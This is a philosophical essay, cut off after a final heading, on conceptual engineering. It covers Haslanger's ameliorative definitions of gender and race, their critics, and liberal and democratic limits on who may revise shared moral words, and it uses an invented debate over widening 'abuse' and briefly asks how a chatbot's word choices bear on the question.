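# Revising moral concepts for justice under democratic constraints, and what it means for AI systems

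## What it means to revise a concept for justice, and why democracy bears on it

Conceptual engineering is the branch of philosophy that assesses concepts, or the meanings of words, and tries to improve them instead of only describing them. Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), the editors of the essay collection *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, count among the standard examples Rudolf Carnap's attempts to replace vague terms with sharper ones and the work of Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT. Since about 2000, Haslanger has proposed new meanings for words such as "woman" and "race", and she measures improvement by social justice. Projects like hers raise a political difficulty that Carnap's mostly did not, because moral and social words belong to everyone who speaks the language, and in a democracy it is far from obvious who gets to change them.

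In an invented country, about four in five speakers use "abuse" within households to mean only bodily violence. Some people there live with a partner who has never struck them but takes their wages, decides whom they may visit and reads their messages. Neighbours call such a marriage "strict", a term that carries no accusation, and the language has no other word for it that does. A social worker who has listened to several hundred of these people proposes widening "abuse" to mean any lasting pattern of conduct by which one member of a household takes away another's power to run their own life.

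Many people object, and not all of them are bullies. Some have been beaten and do not want the word diluted. Others look after a parent with dementia, keep the parent's bank card and lock the front door at night, and ask whether they are now abusers. They fear what the philosopher John Tasioulas, quoted in *On Public Reason & Inflated Concepts* (Schliesser, 2023), calls "conceptual overreach", the expansion of a concept until it includes ideas and demands foreign to it.

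Four in five speakers use "abuse" in the established sense, which the proposal would change. The social worker uses it in the revised sense.

### Words, concepts and beliefs

"Abuse" is a word, a string of sounds or letters that could have meant something else, and other languages use different words for the same meaning. A concept is, roughly, a component of thoughts, such as the one a person uses to classify some households as abusive and others as not. A belief is a whole thought, made up of concepts, that someone takes to be true. Anyone who believes that the man next door abuses his wife has a concept of abuse and has applied it to him.

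Two neighbours who both reserve "abuse" for bodily violence may disagree about whether the man next door hits his wife. This is a disagreement in belief, and a witness could settle it. The social worker and her critics may agree about everything he does, including the wages and the messages, and still disagree about whether it is abuse. More testimony would not settle their disagreement, because it is about which concept the word should express.

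In practice, it can be hard to tell which kind of disagreement is under way. Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023), in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, imagine a philosopher who argues that state-sponsored cyberattacks on central military or civilian targets are always acts of war. With that same sentence, she could be reporting what our concept of war already covers, or making a claim about war itself, whatever our concept of it. She could also be proposing the concept that people ought to have, even if it differs from their current one. When the social worker points at a household and says "that is abuse", she and her listeners may not know which of these she is doing.

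Changing a concept also changes beliefs. In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Queloz and Bieber (2021) argue that imposing a concept on people isn't always milder than imposing a belief. People remain free to decide what falls under the concept, but it can leave them only one reasonable conclusion. If the criteria for a "legitimate" government are exactly the features of the present government, anyone who accepts the concept will end up believing that the present government is legitimate. Similarly, a woman whose wages vanish every month has little choice but to conclude that she lives with abuse once she accepts the revised sense of "abuse". The social worker hopes for this result, but the carer with the dementia patient's bank card has reason to dread it.

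Philosophers dispute what changes when someone engineers a concept. Herman Cappelen, whose theory Koch and colleagues take as the starting point of the recent debate, thinks that engineers try to change not concepts but a word's extension, the set of things it applies to, and its intension, which fixes what it would apply to in any possible situation. His critics think the target is concepts after all, or the mental habits by which people classify and infer. A thought experiment by Jennifer Nado, which Koch and colleagues report, suggests that reformers need to settle little of this. Suppose a God of Semantics revealed that "marriage" refers only to partnerships between a man and a woman, and that no change in usage could alter this. Nado thinks that reformers would keep persuading people to classify same-sex partnerships with opposite-sex ones, and that they would be right not to care about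 the revelation. How people classify cases, and what they then do about them, is what matters for politics.

### Describing a concept and improving it

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, distinguishes several ways to approach a question of the form "What is X?". A conceptual inquiry tries to spell out the concept that speakers already have. A descriptive inquiry tries to find, usually by empirical means, the kind of thing that speakers have been tracking with the word, which may not be what they suppose. In an ameliorative inquiry, which she first called "analytical", we ask what the point of having the concept is, whether it serves legitimate purposes, and which concept would serve them better.

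In the invented country, a lexicographer would correctly define "abuse" as "bodily violence". A sociologist might find that nearly all the households speakers call abusive show a pattern of domination in which blows are only one instrument, a pattern the speakers might not have noticed in their own usage. The social worker asks what people need the word for. They use it to call for help, to warn a friend and to justify stepping into someone else's home, and she argues that a definition confined to blows serves these purposes badly. The dictionary is still right about how people use the word, but that does not answer her criticism.

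Amelioration is conceptual engineering that judges a revised concept by how well it serves a legitimate purpose. For Haslanger that purpose is justice. She wanted accounts of gender and race that would be effective tools against injustice, and she defined both in terms of social hierarchy. Other conceptual engineers apply other standards. Matti Eklund and Kevin Scharp, for instance, explore the idea that the ordinary concept of truth is inconsistent. If it is, logicians may need a replacement, though everyone else can perhaps keep using the ordinary concept. Calling a revised concept "better" therefore means little without specifying the purpose it should serve.

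The word "legitimate" matters here because a tyrant's propaganda office also revises words to suit its purposes. Haslanger sets two conditions on taking over an ordinary word. The semantic condition is that the word's central functions should stay the same, for example that it should still help to organise or explain the core phenomena people used it for. She finds the political condition much harder to state in general terms. It depends on whether the goals are acceptable, on the effects of the change, including unintended ones, on the politics of the setting, and on whether the underlying values are justified. Ordinary usage counts in her method but does not override the rest. The wider sense of "abuse" probably meets the semantic condition, since it still picks out people harmed by members of their own household. The country is quarrelling about whether it meets the political condition.

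The social worker could leave "abuse" alone and coin a new term. Smyth, in *The New Philosopher-Kings*, distinguishes revising a concept that people already have from adding one that they lack. The people who introduced "sexual harassment" into English added a concept. Smyth thinks that someone who adds a term owes the rest of us far less of an explanation, because none of our existing concepts has changed. But a new term has little force at first. Haslanger, in her chapter for Burgess and colleagues, says that she could have invented new theoretical terms for her categories but chose not to, because they would not have had the personal and political effects she wanted. The social worker likewise wants the alarm that "abuse" already causes, which exists because generations of speakers used the word for something else. This is a large part of why revising a concept provokes protests that coining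 a term does not.

### Getting a revised sense into use

Implementation means getting people to use a revised sense. Some philosophers include it in the definition of conceptual engineering. *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* defines the field as "designing, implementing, and evaluating concepts". Koch and colleagues define it more narrowly, as proposing revisionary definitions and reflecting on that activity.

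It is doubtful that anyone can revise a concept at will. Cappelen argues that the facts which fix the meanings of words, such as the history of their use and the judgements of experts, are too messy to understand and in any case outside our control. Steffen Koch, more hopeful, thinks that groups have slow, collective control, because enough speakers can go on using a word as if it had the new meaning until it does. *What's Wrong With “Conceptual Amelioration”?* (2026) makes the more practical objection that reformers often give no plausible account of how their change would come about in the actual world, and that they overrate how much changing concepts contributes to social change. Haslanger, in Burgess and colleagues, answers Cappelen with a historical example. She argues that law, oral contraception and the end of the "family wage" did a great deal to change gender norms, but so did books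 that gave people new concepts for thinking about them.

All of them treat the difficulty of implementation as a limitation, whether or not they think anyone can overcome it. Queloz and Bieber question this, arguing that a liberal democracy has reasons to keep implementation difficult.

### Two plausible claims

*A concept can be popular and still be unjust.* Haslanger recalls in Burgess and colleagues that before 2004, the dominant understanding of marriage in the United States restricted it to one man and one woman, and many people found a marriage between two men or two women unintelligible. If a same-sex couple complained that the law excluded them from marriage, others could reply that there was no such marriage to be excluded from. Near-universal agreement on this understanding was not evidence that it treated same-sex couples fairly, because they were a small minority. Even their own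 agreement would not have settled the matter, since, as Haslanger points out, most people, including the disadvantaged, take part in unjust practices without noticing.

*Nobody is entitled to decide for everyone else what their shared moral words mean.* Queloz and Bieber quote the political theorist Judith Shklar, who held that no theory is even remotely liberal if it lets public authorities "impose beliefs and even a vocabulary" on citizens as they see fit. The claim applies even if the authorities are right. Smyth, an atheist, says he believes humanity would be better off if the concept of God included the idea of a myth. But he denies that this belief, even if true, gives him any authority to change the concept for religious people, in whose lives it is central.

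The two claims do not contradict each other, because one is about the quality of concepts and the other about the standing of persons, but they conflict in practice when someone needs a rule. Suppose that a school board in the invented country has to decide how its textbooks will use "abuse". If the board uses the word as most people do, it avoids dictating a meaning of its own, but it does not help the woman without her wages, simply because too few people are in her position. Using whichever sense best serves justice would help her, but someone would have to decide which sense that is on behalf of the carers and the survivors of beatings, who have thought about the matter and disagree. A vote would give everyone a say, but it would only produce another popular sense and leave the outvoted with a meaning they reject.

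Haslanger writes that we should sometimes try to take control over meanings because "if we don't, others will", so holding back would not protect us from the powerful. Queloz and Bieber answer that any means of control the reformers build will also be available to those others.

### Which concept is best, who may promote it, who may enforce it

Disputes of this kind often run together three questions that can have different answers.

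Which concept is best depends on the purpose it is meant to serve. Queloz and Bieber divide the question into the choice of a goal and the choice of a concept to serve it, and they think reasonable people can disagree about both. Two people who equally want to free the controlled partners may disagree about whether the wider sense of "abuse" will achieve this, since judges and neighbours might begin to take the word less seriously. A concept's effects are also hard to foresee. Queloz and Bieber give the example of Nietzsche, whose concept of the *Übermensch* was adopted by the nationalist and anti-Semitic movements he abhorred.

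*Who may promote it?* To promote a revised sense is to try to get others to adopt it, by arguing for it or by using the word that way and explaining why. In a free country nearly anyone may do this, including people whose concepts are bad. But some ways of doing it are open to objection even when the concept is good. In *Epistemic paternalism via conceptual engineering*, Kitsik discusses conceptual engineers who reshape other people's concepts to make those people reason better, without consulting them or openly persuading them. She argues that those people could reasonably see this as a violation of their sovereignty over their own beliefs. This objection doesn't apply to the social worker who defends her definition at a public meeting, but it would if she put the definition into the exercises of a school reader without telling anyone. When Haslanger first took over the words "man" and "woman",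 she recognised that her authority to do so was open to question, and twenty years later she judged the step more problematic than she had realised.

*Who may enforce it?* Enforcing a revised sense means making people use it whether or not they are persuaded, as when an examination board fails pupils who keep to the old one. Queloz and Bieber distinguish claiming the authority to tell people which concepts to use from having the power to make them comply. They call this difference the "enforcement gap" and regard it as an essential feature of liberal democracy, but they allow exceptions for fields such as medicine, where doctors need to mean the same thing by the name of a disease.

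The social worker may be right about the best concept and free to promote it, yet have no right to enforce it. A legislature may define "abuse" badly even when it is fully entitled to set the word's meaning for a statute. Smyth objects that his colleagues treat facts about which concept would be most useful as if these decided what anyone may do to other people's concepts. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that, because reformers may not impose the revised sense, there was nothing wrong with the established one.

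This question arises for AI systems because a system that answers in words must use them in some sense. Suppose the woman without her wages describes her marriage to a chatbot and asks whether it is abuse. If the chatbot says no, it uses the established sense of the word, which is called following the majority. If it says yes, it uses a revised sense that the majority has not adopted, which is called leading. It could instead explain both senses without giving a flat yes or no, but it would still have to put one first and choose words to describe her marriage. Whether any of these replies is neutral is disputed. The chatbot cannot fail her in an examination, so it looks more like a promoter of concepts than an enforcer. But it may give the same answer to many people who never compare answers, and Queloz and Bieber expressly allow that the body with power over a society's concepts could be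 a private corporation.

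## Judging whether a concept in use serves injustice

Most people in the invented country are content with the current concept of "abuse", and the social worker has to show why they should not be. Her indignation proves little, since the survivors of beatings who oppose her are indignant too. Haslanger's method gives her a way to argue. Haslanger's descriptions of the method vary between papers, but it centers on three questions that anyone can ask about a concept in use.

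### Three questions about a concept

*What is the concept for?* Haslanger thinks a concept's purpose has to pick out the truths that matter. Stating truths isn't enough of a purpose, because she could list any number of them about her physical surroundings without having a theory of anything. For gender and race, she wanted to identify and explain lasting inequalities, including those that social forces maintain but people attribute to biology. She also wanted concepts that would capture the differences among women of different races and classes.

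*Do people apply the concept they think they apply?* In *What Good Are Our Intuitions?* (2006), Haslanger distinguished a speaker's manifest concept, the one she thinks guides her, from her operative concept, the one that best fits the distinctions she draws in practice. In *Is Haslanger's ameliorative project a successful conceptual engineering project?* (2022), Pinder imagines a speaker, Ela, who thinks she calls a dish "spicy" when it contains lots of spices. But she also uses the word for dishes full of herbs, so her manifest and operative concepts differ.

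The same could be true of "abuse". Suppose nobody in the country calls it abuse when two grown brothers who share a house hit each other over a football match. Asked for a definition, the neighbours say "bodily violence in the home". But they apply the word only to violence that keeps one person subordinate to another, and most of them have never noticed the difference.

Haslanger calls the concept a speaker ought to use, all things considered, given the facts and her purposes, the target concept. It doesn't have to be a reformer's concept. In Pinder's example, Ela should perhaps say "spicy" only of dishes with lots of chilli, because that is how everyone around her uses the word.

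When the manifest and operative concepts differ, Haslanger sees several ways to resolve the mismatch. The neighbours could change their definition to fit their verdicts, or change their verdicts to fit the definition and start calling the brothers' brawl abuse. They could also change both to fit the target concept. If the social worker is right about the target concept, only the last option clearly helps the woman whose wages vanish.

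A mismatch of this kind is not in itself an injustice, and Ela wrongs nobody. Haslanger objects to ideology, by which she means shared concepts, assumptions and habits of inference that people use to coordinate their lives but that have gone wrong. These may keep people from seeing something important or organise them in unjust ways, and calling a marriage "strict" might do both.

To show that a concept plays such a role, we need to know what system it contributes to. Haslanger (2019) explains in *How Not to Change the Subject* that a social practice can have a function relative to a social system, whatever the participants believe they are doing, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood relative to the circulatory system. Her example comes from the economic historian Claudia Goldin, who studied white working women in the United States between 1870 and 1922. Most were unmarried and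 expected to leave work when they married, so they had little reason or opportunity to acquire skills that would pay over a lifetime. Marriage was one of several causes that helped keep men and women in different jobs.

This is evidence about an institution, and evidence about a concept is harder to get. Haslanger's example is same-sex marriage, where she thinks the concept itself was a barrier to change. The social worker would need similar evidence. Her case would be stronger if she found that judges turn women away because no one has struck them, and weaker if the judges would have turned them away under any definition.

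### The definition of "woman"

Haslanger's best-known application of the method is the definition of "woman" in her 2000 paper. In its fuller version, a person S is a woman if and only if S meets three conditions:

1. People regularly and for the most part observe or imagine S to have bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's biological role in reproduction.
2. In the dominant ideology of S's society, these features mark S as someone who ought to occupy certain kinds of social position, and those positions are in fact subordinate.
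3. The fact that S meets conditions 1 and 2 plays a role in S's systematic subordination. That is, S's social position is oppressive along some dimension, partly for this reason.

The phrase "observe or imagine" makes condition 1 depend on how other people see S's body, so Haslanger accepts that someone could be a woman without having a female body. Condition 2 concerns a widely accepted, usually unstated picture of the world that seems to those who accept it to justify treating S in a certain way. Nobody has to intend harm, because Haslanger follows the philosophers Marilyn Frye and Iris Young in understanding oppression as a structure that well-meaning people maintain through ordinary habits, markets and bureaucracies. Because condition 3 requires subordination only "along some dimension", the definition includes people who are well off in most other ways. The definition of "man" is the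 same, with "male" replacing "female" and privilege replacing subordination.

Suppose a hospital board passes over a surgeon for head of department because it assumes she will soon be at home with children. She has money, authority and her patients' respect, but everyone sees her as female, and the board denies her the post because of what it concludes from this about her proper place. She is therefore a woman on Haslanger's definition as well as on everyone else's.

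Suppose, though, that an engineer lives in a small community where everyone can see that she is female but no one treats her differently because of it. Her sex makes no difference to her pay, her safety, her share of the housework or how seriously people take her. She fails condition 3, so on Haslanger's definition she is not a woman. Almost any speaker of English would call this absurd and say the definition must be wrong.

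Haslanger doubts that there are many such people, if any, but she grants that there could be. She denies that they are counterexamples, because she was proposing a category for feminists to organise their theories around, not making a claim about what a word covers. Unsubordinated females do not belong in a category meant for studying subordination. We can still call the engineer "female". Haslanger even welcomes the result, since she thinks feminism should aim for a day when there are no longer any women in her sense, though there would still be females.

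I think this reply works against anyone who simply appeals to usage, because Haslanger said at the outset that usage would not override other considerations. But she also says that the important question is whether marginalising someone conflicts with the feminist values behind the inquiry, not whether a definition marginalises anyone. She must therefore take seriously any critic who can show such a conflict.

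She defines race similarly. A group is a race in a given context if people there take certain bodily features as signs of ancestry in some region, and if doing so helps to place the group's members above or below others. By this definition, the Irish and the Italians were once races in the United States but no longer are.

### Trans women and Jenkins's two concepts

In *Amelioration and inclusion*, Jenkins (2016) finds such a conflict. She argues that the definition marginalises trans women (people recorded as male at birth who identify as women). Some of them do not pass as female, so other people neither observe nor imagine the bodily features that condition 1 requires. Haslanger's earlier defence, as Ritchey (2021) reports it in *A Critical Analysis*, is that the definition may leave out some people we would ordinarily call women but includes all those who are oppressed. Jenkins replies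 that it leaves out some trans women and that adopting it would make their marginalisation worse.

Jenkins proposes two target concepts instead of one. The first, which is close to Haslanger's, treats gender as a social class, and the second treats it as an identity. Roughly, someone has a female gender identity if she has an internal "map" of the kind that would guide a person classed as a woman through the social and material realities of that class. Jenkins holds that feminists need both concepts equally.

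In a passage that Pinder quotes, Haslanger concedes that her conditions leave out women whom others prevent from presenting as women. Pinder treats this as a limit on where the definition is useful. He thinks it exposes the subordination of people whom others take to be female, but not the injustice that trans people face. He adds that it may be inappropriate to use the definition now, while trans people are fighting for recognition.

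Other philosophers have questioned whether Jenkins's objection is complete, or whether it succeeds at all. *Feminist Aims and a Trans-Inclusive Definition of “Woman”* (2018) complains that Jenkins never explains why the exclusion goes against feminist aims, and argues that it does so because denying trans identities reinforces cultural ideas that perpetuate violence. Tomas Bogardus rejects the goal of a definition that includes everyone who identifies as a woman. He argues that being a woman, whatever it consists in, is different from identifying as one. Someone who agrees with him will not regard the exclusion as a mistake about who is a woman, but could still object to it if it led to harm. Haslanger can't defend her definition in this way, because she has accepted that the people it excludes are women.

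### Resistance, and a new word instead

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Linguistic innovation for gender terms*, report Mari Mikkola's objection, which is about ordinary speakers. She distinguishes rules that make something what it is, like the rules of chess, from rules that regulate something that would exist without them, as speed limits regulate driving. Mikkola thinks many feminists regard harmful gender norms as part of what makes someone a woman, while most other people regard them as bad rules imposed on women. Those other people will ask why anyone would want to abolish women when we could abolish the rules. Many of them also enjoy being women and are proud of it, and they will not welcome a definition that implies they are proud of being subordinate.

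One could reply that Haslanger never needed everyone to adopt her definition. She didn't if she was writing only for theorists, but that fits badly with her reason for keeping the old words, which was to affect her readers personally and politically. How strongly people would resist the definition is an empirical question that Mikkola's argument does not settle.

Simion and Kelp suspect that a definition of "woman" that includes subordination would change little even if people accepted it. People can recognise drakes by their plumage without knowing that a drake is a male duck. Similarly, they classify passers-by as women at a glance, and would go on doing so whatever definition they had endorsed. Someone who knows that a bird is a drake, and knows what "drake" means, can't still wonder whether it is male. But people who had classified a stranger as a woman would still find it an open question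 whether she is subordinated, and Simion and Kelp take this to show that they would still be using the old concept. Simion and Kelp also fear that in a society that already regards women as inferior, such a definition would make mistreatment easier to excuse.

Simion and Kelp also don't think Jenkins's second concept rescues the project. The class concept can help abolish subordination only if people have it in mind whenever they say "woman", but trans women are included only if the same word expresses the identity concept. The word cannot express both at once. This is a problem only for those who want abolition, though, and Simion and Kelp allow that Jenkins might achieve justice in another way.

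Their own proposal is to keep the concept and replace the word. They suggest using "she" as a noun, so that someone is a she exactly when she is a woman, together with a social norm against saying "woman", in recognition of the injustices women have suffered. They are open to other words. They cite as a precedent the change from "Negro" to "Black" in English. It did not end racism, but they think it acknowledged an injustice, imposed a social penalty on people who kept using the old term, and gave hearers a reason to distrust what those people said.

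Because the concept stays as it is, people can still be proud of falling under it, which deals with Mikkola's worry. Simion and Kelp say this also deals with the worry about trans inclusion, since the new word would cover exactly the people the old one covers. I am less convinced of this, because speakers disagree about whether "woman" covers trans women and would carry that disagreement over to "she".

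Whether a new word is the right remedy also depends on what is wrong with the old one. Simion and Kelp's proposal suits a word that covers the right cases but has a bad history. The social worker wants to keep the associations of "abuse" and change which cases it covers. A new word that covered the same cases would still leave out the woman without her wages.

### What may justify moving the boundary

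If the boundaries are the problem, someone who wants to move them needs a justification, and philosophers disagree about what would count as one. Marques (2020), in *Amelioration vs Perversion*, reports an exchange between Mona Simion and Paul-Mikhail Catapang Podosky. Simion (2017) allows a concept to be ameliorated only insofar as there is no epistemic loss, meaning roughly that the change must not leave us worse placed to know things. If "abuse" came to cover the control of money, a doctor could no longer tell from that word in a patient's file that somebody had hit her. Doctors could easily repair this loss by writing "physical abuse".

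Podosky (2018) rejects epistemic loss as the criterion. He holds that a concept may be revised whenever the revision can influence the world, provided that the desired influence is feasible, meaning that the concept could come to represent social reality accurately. Marques gives the example of marriage. Revising the concept to include same-sex couples was feasible because legislatures could change the law so that the revised concept would fit it.

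One rule requires a revised concept to be accurate already, while the other allows it to become accurate through its own effects. I think Podosky is right that concepts can do this in the social world, where they help to create what they describe, and that it matters. But neither rule excludes enough concepts. A regime that sets out to make fanatics into heroes may well succeed, and its concept of heroism will then accurately describe whom people admire.

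Marques makes this complaint about Podosky's test. She asks when a revision is morally and politically legitimate, and she doesn't think good intentions can settle that, because people who do terrible things are often convinced of their own virtue. Haslanger wrote that whether an analysis improves on existing meanings depends on the purposes of the inquiry. Marques finds it naive to infer from this that good purposes make a revision an amelioration.

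Marques calls an illegitimate revision a "meaning perversion". A revision is a perversion in the *causal* sense if it hijacks language in a way that makes people worse off. It is a perversion in the *constitutive* sense if the speaker relies on the values a word carries while applying it to something that doesn't fit them, which erodes those values. Her clearest example is the Soviet "free election", in which a citizen received a ballot with one name on it and put it in a box in plain view. The phrase carried approval that belongs to real elections, and its misuse left people without words for what they were living through. She considers a revision permissible only if it is a perversion in neither sense.

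The causal half of the test is hard to apply as stated. Marques says that any revision is likely to have some unintended harmful consequences, so a ban on all harmful revisions would rule out almost every revision. "Harmful" has to mean something like harmful on balance, and she admits that we often cannot predict the balance. She adds the constitutive half because we can know in advance whether a word fits the thing someone applies it to.

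Marques's test works in clear cases. Calling something abuse presupposes that it is a serious wrong. Taking a wife's wages and reading her messages is plausibly a serious wrong. Locking the front door so that a parent with dementia does not wander into traffic is not, even though it takes away some of the parent's power to run her own life. The test gives the social worker a reason to redraft her definition to exclude the carers. But she and her critics disagree about many of the cases in between because they disagree about whether the conduct is a serious wrong, and the test can't settle that.

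Marques is less willing than Haslanger to redefine race. She argues that giving a referent to a term that has had none cannot be an improvement if it makes serious harm more likely. She thinks ordinary race terms refer to nothing, because most people suppose that they name biological groups, and no such groups exist. She reports that most people on the left in Portugal avoid the word *raça*. She doubts that anyone knows whether a social definition of race would make society fairer, and she prefers to speak of racialised practices.

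### What a word was about all along

So far, amelioration has meant giving a word a new meaning. In 2000 Haslanger described her project this way and said she was not prepared to defend the claim that her categories were what talk about gender and race is "really" about. By 2006 she was defending that claim. Pinder attributes the change largely to the influence of Robert Stalnaker, who became Haslanger's colleague in 1998. Haslanger has since called her own discussion of these matters "confused and confusing".

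The later view rests on externalism, the theory that what a word means depends on the world as well as on what speakers have in mind. In Haslanger's version, people attach a word to a type of thing by pointing to clear examples, and the word then covers everything else of that type, even if nobody can define it. She suggests that people typically apply "woman" to individuals who meet her conditions. If so, she writes, to offer her definition is "not to propose a new meaning, but to reveal an existing one".

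Haslanger gives a fuller account in *How Not to Change the Subject*. She now holds that a concept's content is a division of all actual and possible things into those that fall under the concept and those that don't. Two people can share this division but understand it very differently, as a vet and a dog owner do with dogs. She describes a visitor, Asha, who loves the redbuds in Massachusetts for their spring flowers and the spicewoods in Kentucky for their summer shade. Asha then learns that they are the same species. Neither word has changed its meaning, but she now understands both better.

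Haslanger calls an improvement of this kind epistemic amelioration. In semantic amelioration, the division itself changes. Her example is the metre, which has been redefined at least six times since 1798, sometimes with a tiny change in length, and which we can still sensibly regard as one concept. She thinks marriage could be another example. In her account, the word once applied only to couples of a man and a woman, people learned that this drew attention away from a broader and more important group, and they shifted the word to cover that group. She presents this as a coherent possibility without insisting that it happened.

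According to externalism, people in the invented country fix the meaning of "abuse" by the households that everyone calls abusive, and the word covers anything of the same type. Suppose that type is domination, the pattern that a sociologist might find in those households. Then the marriage of the woman without her wages was abuse before the social worker said so, and the four in five who deny it are wrong by the standard of their own concept.

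If Haslanger is right, a majority can be mistaken about what its own words mean. Polling people for their definitions of "abuse", or for their verdicts on cases, would not reveal the word's meaning, since both can be mistaken. Some ameliorations would then correct usage without changing any meaning, and they would need a different defence. The social worker would have to show her neighbours that they had misjudged where a boundary was, rather than persuade them to move it, and for this she needs evidence about households more than arguments about justice. Externalism also weakens Simion and Kelp's argument from drakes. Before that afternoon, it was an open question for Asha whether redbuds were spicewoods, but this did not show that the two words had different contents.

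The weak point is the step from the clear examples to the type. The households that everyone calls abusive share both domination and violence, so pointing to them does not settle which of these the word is about. Herman Cappelen raises a related difficulty about functions. He thinks "freedom" has no function specific enough to guide a revision, beyond letting us talk about freedom, because people do endlessly many other things with the word. Haslanger answers that a concept has a function relative to a system, and that we choose the system by asking the questions that matter to us. This is reasonable, but it makes the function depend again on which purposes we choose. If the social worker finds domination where the police officer finds violence, they may be asking different questions about the same households without either misreading the facts.

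For this reason, the claim that a word meant something all along deserves some suspicion when the person making it wants the word to mean that. The claim may be true and well supported, but it also spares the speaker from having to justify a change, so it would be as useful to a ministry of propaganda as to a social worker. Haslanger offers no rule for deciding when to correct people's understanding of a concept and when to change its content, because she regards that as a matter of judgement.

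### Whether Haslanger's project succeeded

Pinder points out that the most famous example of conceptual engineering, Haslanger's definition of "woman", at first makes the practice look unpromising. If Haslanger was trying to change how people in general use the word, she has failed. Hardly anyone thinks the sentence "One day women won't be oppressed on the basis of their perceived sex" is false by definition, as it would be if her definition had caught on. If she was trying to reveal what "woman" already means, she may have succeeded, but then she was describing a concept rather than engineering one. Pinder also considers Derek Ball's suggestion that a revisionary definition can settle what a word meant all along once everyone in the discussion accepts it, but not everyone has accepted Haslanger's.

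Pinder prefers a third reading. He argues that in 2000 Haslanger was introducing theoretical terms to make readers see familiar categories as positions in a hierarchy. He can cite her statement that she wanted to offer resources for judicious use, not to legislate which terms people use in all contexts. On this reading he judges the project a success. The definitions put hierarchy at the centre, and many philosophy students and other readers have come across them.

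Pinder's verdict depends on his view that every project sets its own standard of success. Simion and Kelp have elsewhere proposed a stricter standard, under which an engineered concept succeeds only if people keep using it because it does what its designer intended. Pinder doubts that Haslanger's definitions would meet it, since people may keep discussing them just because they are provocative and come from a well-known philosopher. He also grants that their effect on readers is an empirical question, and he cites no study of it. He shows that the definitions can serve as a tool for criticism, but not that they have reduced any injustice.

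If we judge the social worker by her own aims, as Pinder recommends, her task is harder than Haslanger's. She needs readers to see strict marriages differently, and she also needs neighbours and judges to act on what they see.

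## Checking a revision against liberal and democratic limits on power

The social worker needs neighbours and judges to change how they use a word. Suppose her government offers to help by creating a permanent office that can put any new definition into every schoolbook, newspaper and official form within a year, beginning with hers. Queloz and Bieber argue that she has a reason to refuse, even if her definition is excellent and the officials are honest. They support a liberal constraint on power over concepts because someone might abuse that power, and a democratic constraint on grounds of consent.

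Both parts assume that such an office is possible. Cappelen would deny this, because he thinks nobody controls meanings. Queloz and Bieber reply that how much control anyone has depends partly on the institutions a society chooses to build. For example, the World Health Organization publishes and periodically revises the International Classification of Diseases, which doctors, regulators, drug companies and insurers all use. Courts control legal terms in a similar way. People in medicine and law have to use the prescribed concepts to qualify and advance. A society could extend arrangements like these to everyone.

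These examples show that institutions can control how people use words when those people need a licence from them. A whole population would be harder to control, since nobody loses a licence for what they say at home. But the argument doesn't depend on complete control being feasible, because its authors hold that their reasons also apply, with less force, to partial control.

### The danger of abuse

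The liberal part adapts what the political theorist Judith Shklar called the "liberalism of fear". Shklar did not start from natural rights or an ideal of personal development. She started from the memory of the cruelty that differences in power have made possible, and she thought politics should prevent the worst before it pursues the best. *Judith Shklar's Ethos of Skeptical Vigilance* quotes her view that liberalism must confine itself to politics and to "proposals to restrain potential abusers of power". Applied to concepts, the argument goes roughly as follows:

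1. A power to get good concepts into general use is also a power to get bad ones into general use.
2. Some of the people who hold a power will abuse it unless something prevents them.
3. A liberal society should give an institution only as much power as it is willing to see in the wrong hands.
4. A general power over concepts would be too dangerous in the wrong hands.
5. A liberal society therefore has a reason not to create this power, even if its first holders would use it well.

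For the first premise, Queloz and Bieber cite Victor Klemperer, who chronicled the language of the Nazi regime. He wrote that for twelve years the regime's newspapers, broadcasts and schoolbooks increasingly reserved "heroism" for military daring, and did so by example, without needing a definition. Klemperer later met young people who sincerely wanted to repair their education but slipped back into Nazi ways of thinking as soon as heroism came up. A kinder government could have used schoolbooks in the same way to teach children that nurses are heroes.

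Klemperer's case shows that the means of changing concepts also work for bad purposes. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous power over concepts is by itself, because the Nazis also controlled the police and the press. Two other examples, George Orwell's Newspeak and the lessons that Aldous Huxley's characters hear in their sleep, come from novels, and Queloz and Bieber admit that Huxley exaggerated what conditioning can do.

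Shklar thought every page of political history supported the second premise. She applied it to powerful private actors as well as governments, since she cared about the distinction between the powerful and the weak. People may have most to fear when the state is too weak to restrain those private actors. A publisher that supplied every school in the invented country would therefore be as concerning as a ministry.

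A reformer is most likely to object to the fourth premise, since people who suffer under the existing concepts may think that the wrong people already have this power. Hall's *Complacent and Conservative?* defends Shklar's liberalism against a similar charge of protecting the status quo. But the argument can hold even if existing concepts are quite unjust, because it rests on the claim that a new power over them would probably end up with people who were already powerful, and that these people often benefit from the concepts the reformer wants to change.

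### Why voting on each revision is not enough

The democratic part starts from the premise that democracy requires the consent of the governed. People give or withhold consent according to their concept of legitimacy, and a body that controlled concepts in every area of life could tailor that concept to fit whatever it did. Queloz and Bieber call this "the engineering of consent", a phrase from the public relations pioneer Edward Bernays. They argue that consent engineered by the powerful is not real consent, because it no longer restrains them.

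Letting citizens vote on the revisions seems to solve this problem. Queloz and Bieber imagine a society with open elections and majority rule, where a Ministry of Conceptual Engineering can get people to adopt whichever concepts the majority has chosen. Nobody there can complain that the ministry acts without democratic approval.

Suppose the invented country has such a ministry. After a fair debate, parliament votes to widen "abuse", and within a year the ministry has almost everyone using the revised sense. Two years later, a different majority decides that "censorship" should mean only the destruction of printed books, and the ministry succeeds again. When a later government closes a television station, some people are angry, but few of them think of this as censorship, and those who do struggle to explain what they mean. The government wins the next election. The problem is that, although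 a majority approved every step, voters ended up judging the government with concepts that earlier governments had chosen for them.

If parliament closes the television station by an ordinary vote, the losing side can still call this censorship and campaign on it at the next election. Once the ministry has enforced the decisions, the losing side may no longer be able to make its complaint understood. The fault therefore lies in how enforcing the decisions gradually affects later votes, not in how the decisions were made.

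All of us got most of our concepts from people who had authority over us, and schoolchildren learn even arithmetic under some compulsion. Queloz and Bieber accept this, and say that if we ruled out every concept whose spread owed something to power, we would have none left to think with. The argument is therefore plausible only as an objection to concentrating power over concepts so that the government, or anyone else, can decide how everybody judges it.

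Even so, the argument is strongest for words such as "legitimacy", "liberty" and "justice", which people use to judge those who govern them. It also applies to "abuse", which seems a more domestic matter. If the police may enter a home when they suspect abuse, a government that controls the word's meaning can extend its own powers by widening it, and citizens who have accepted the wider meaning will be less inclined to object.

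### Exceptions and checks

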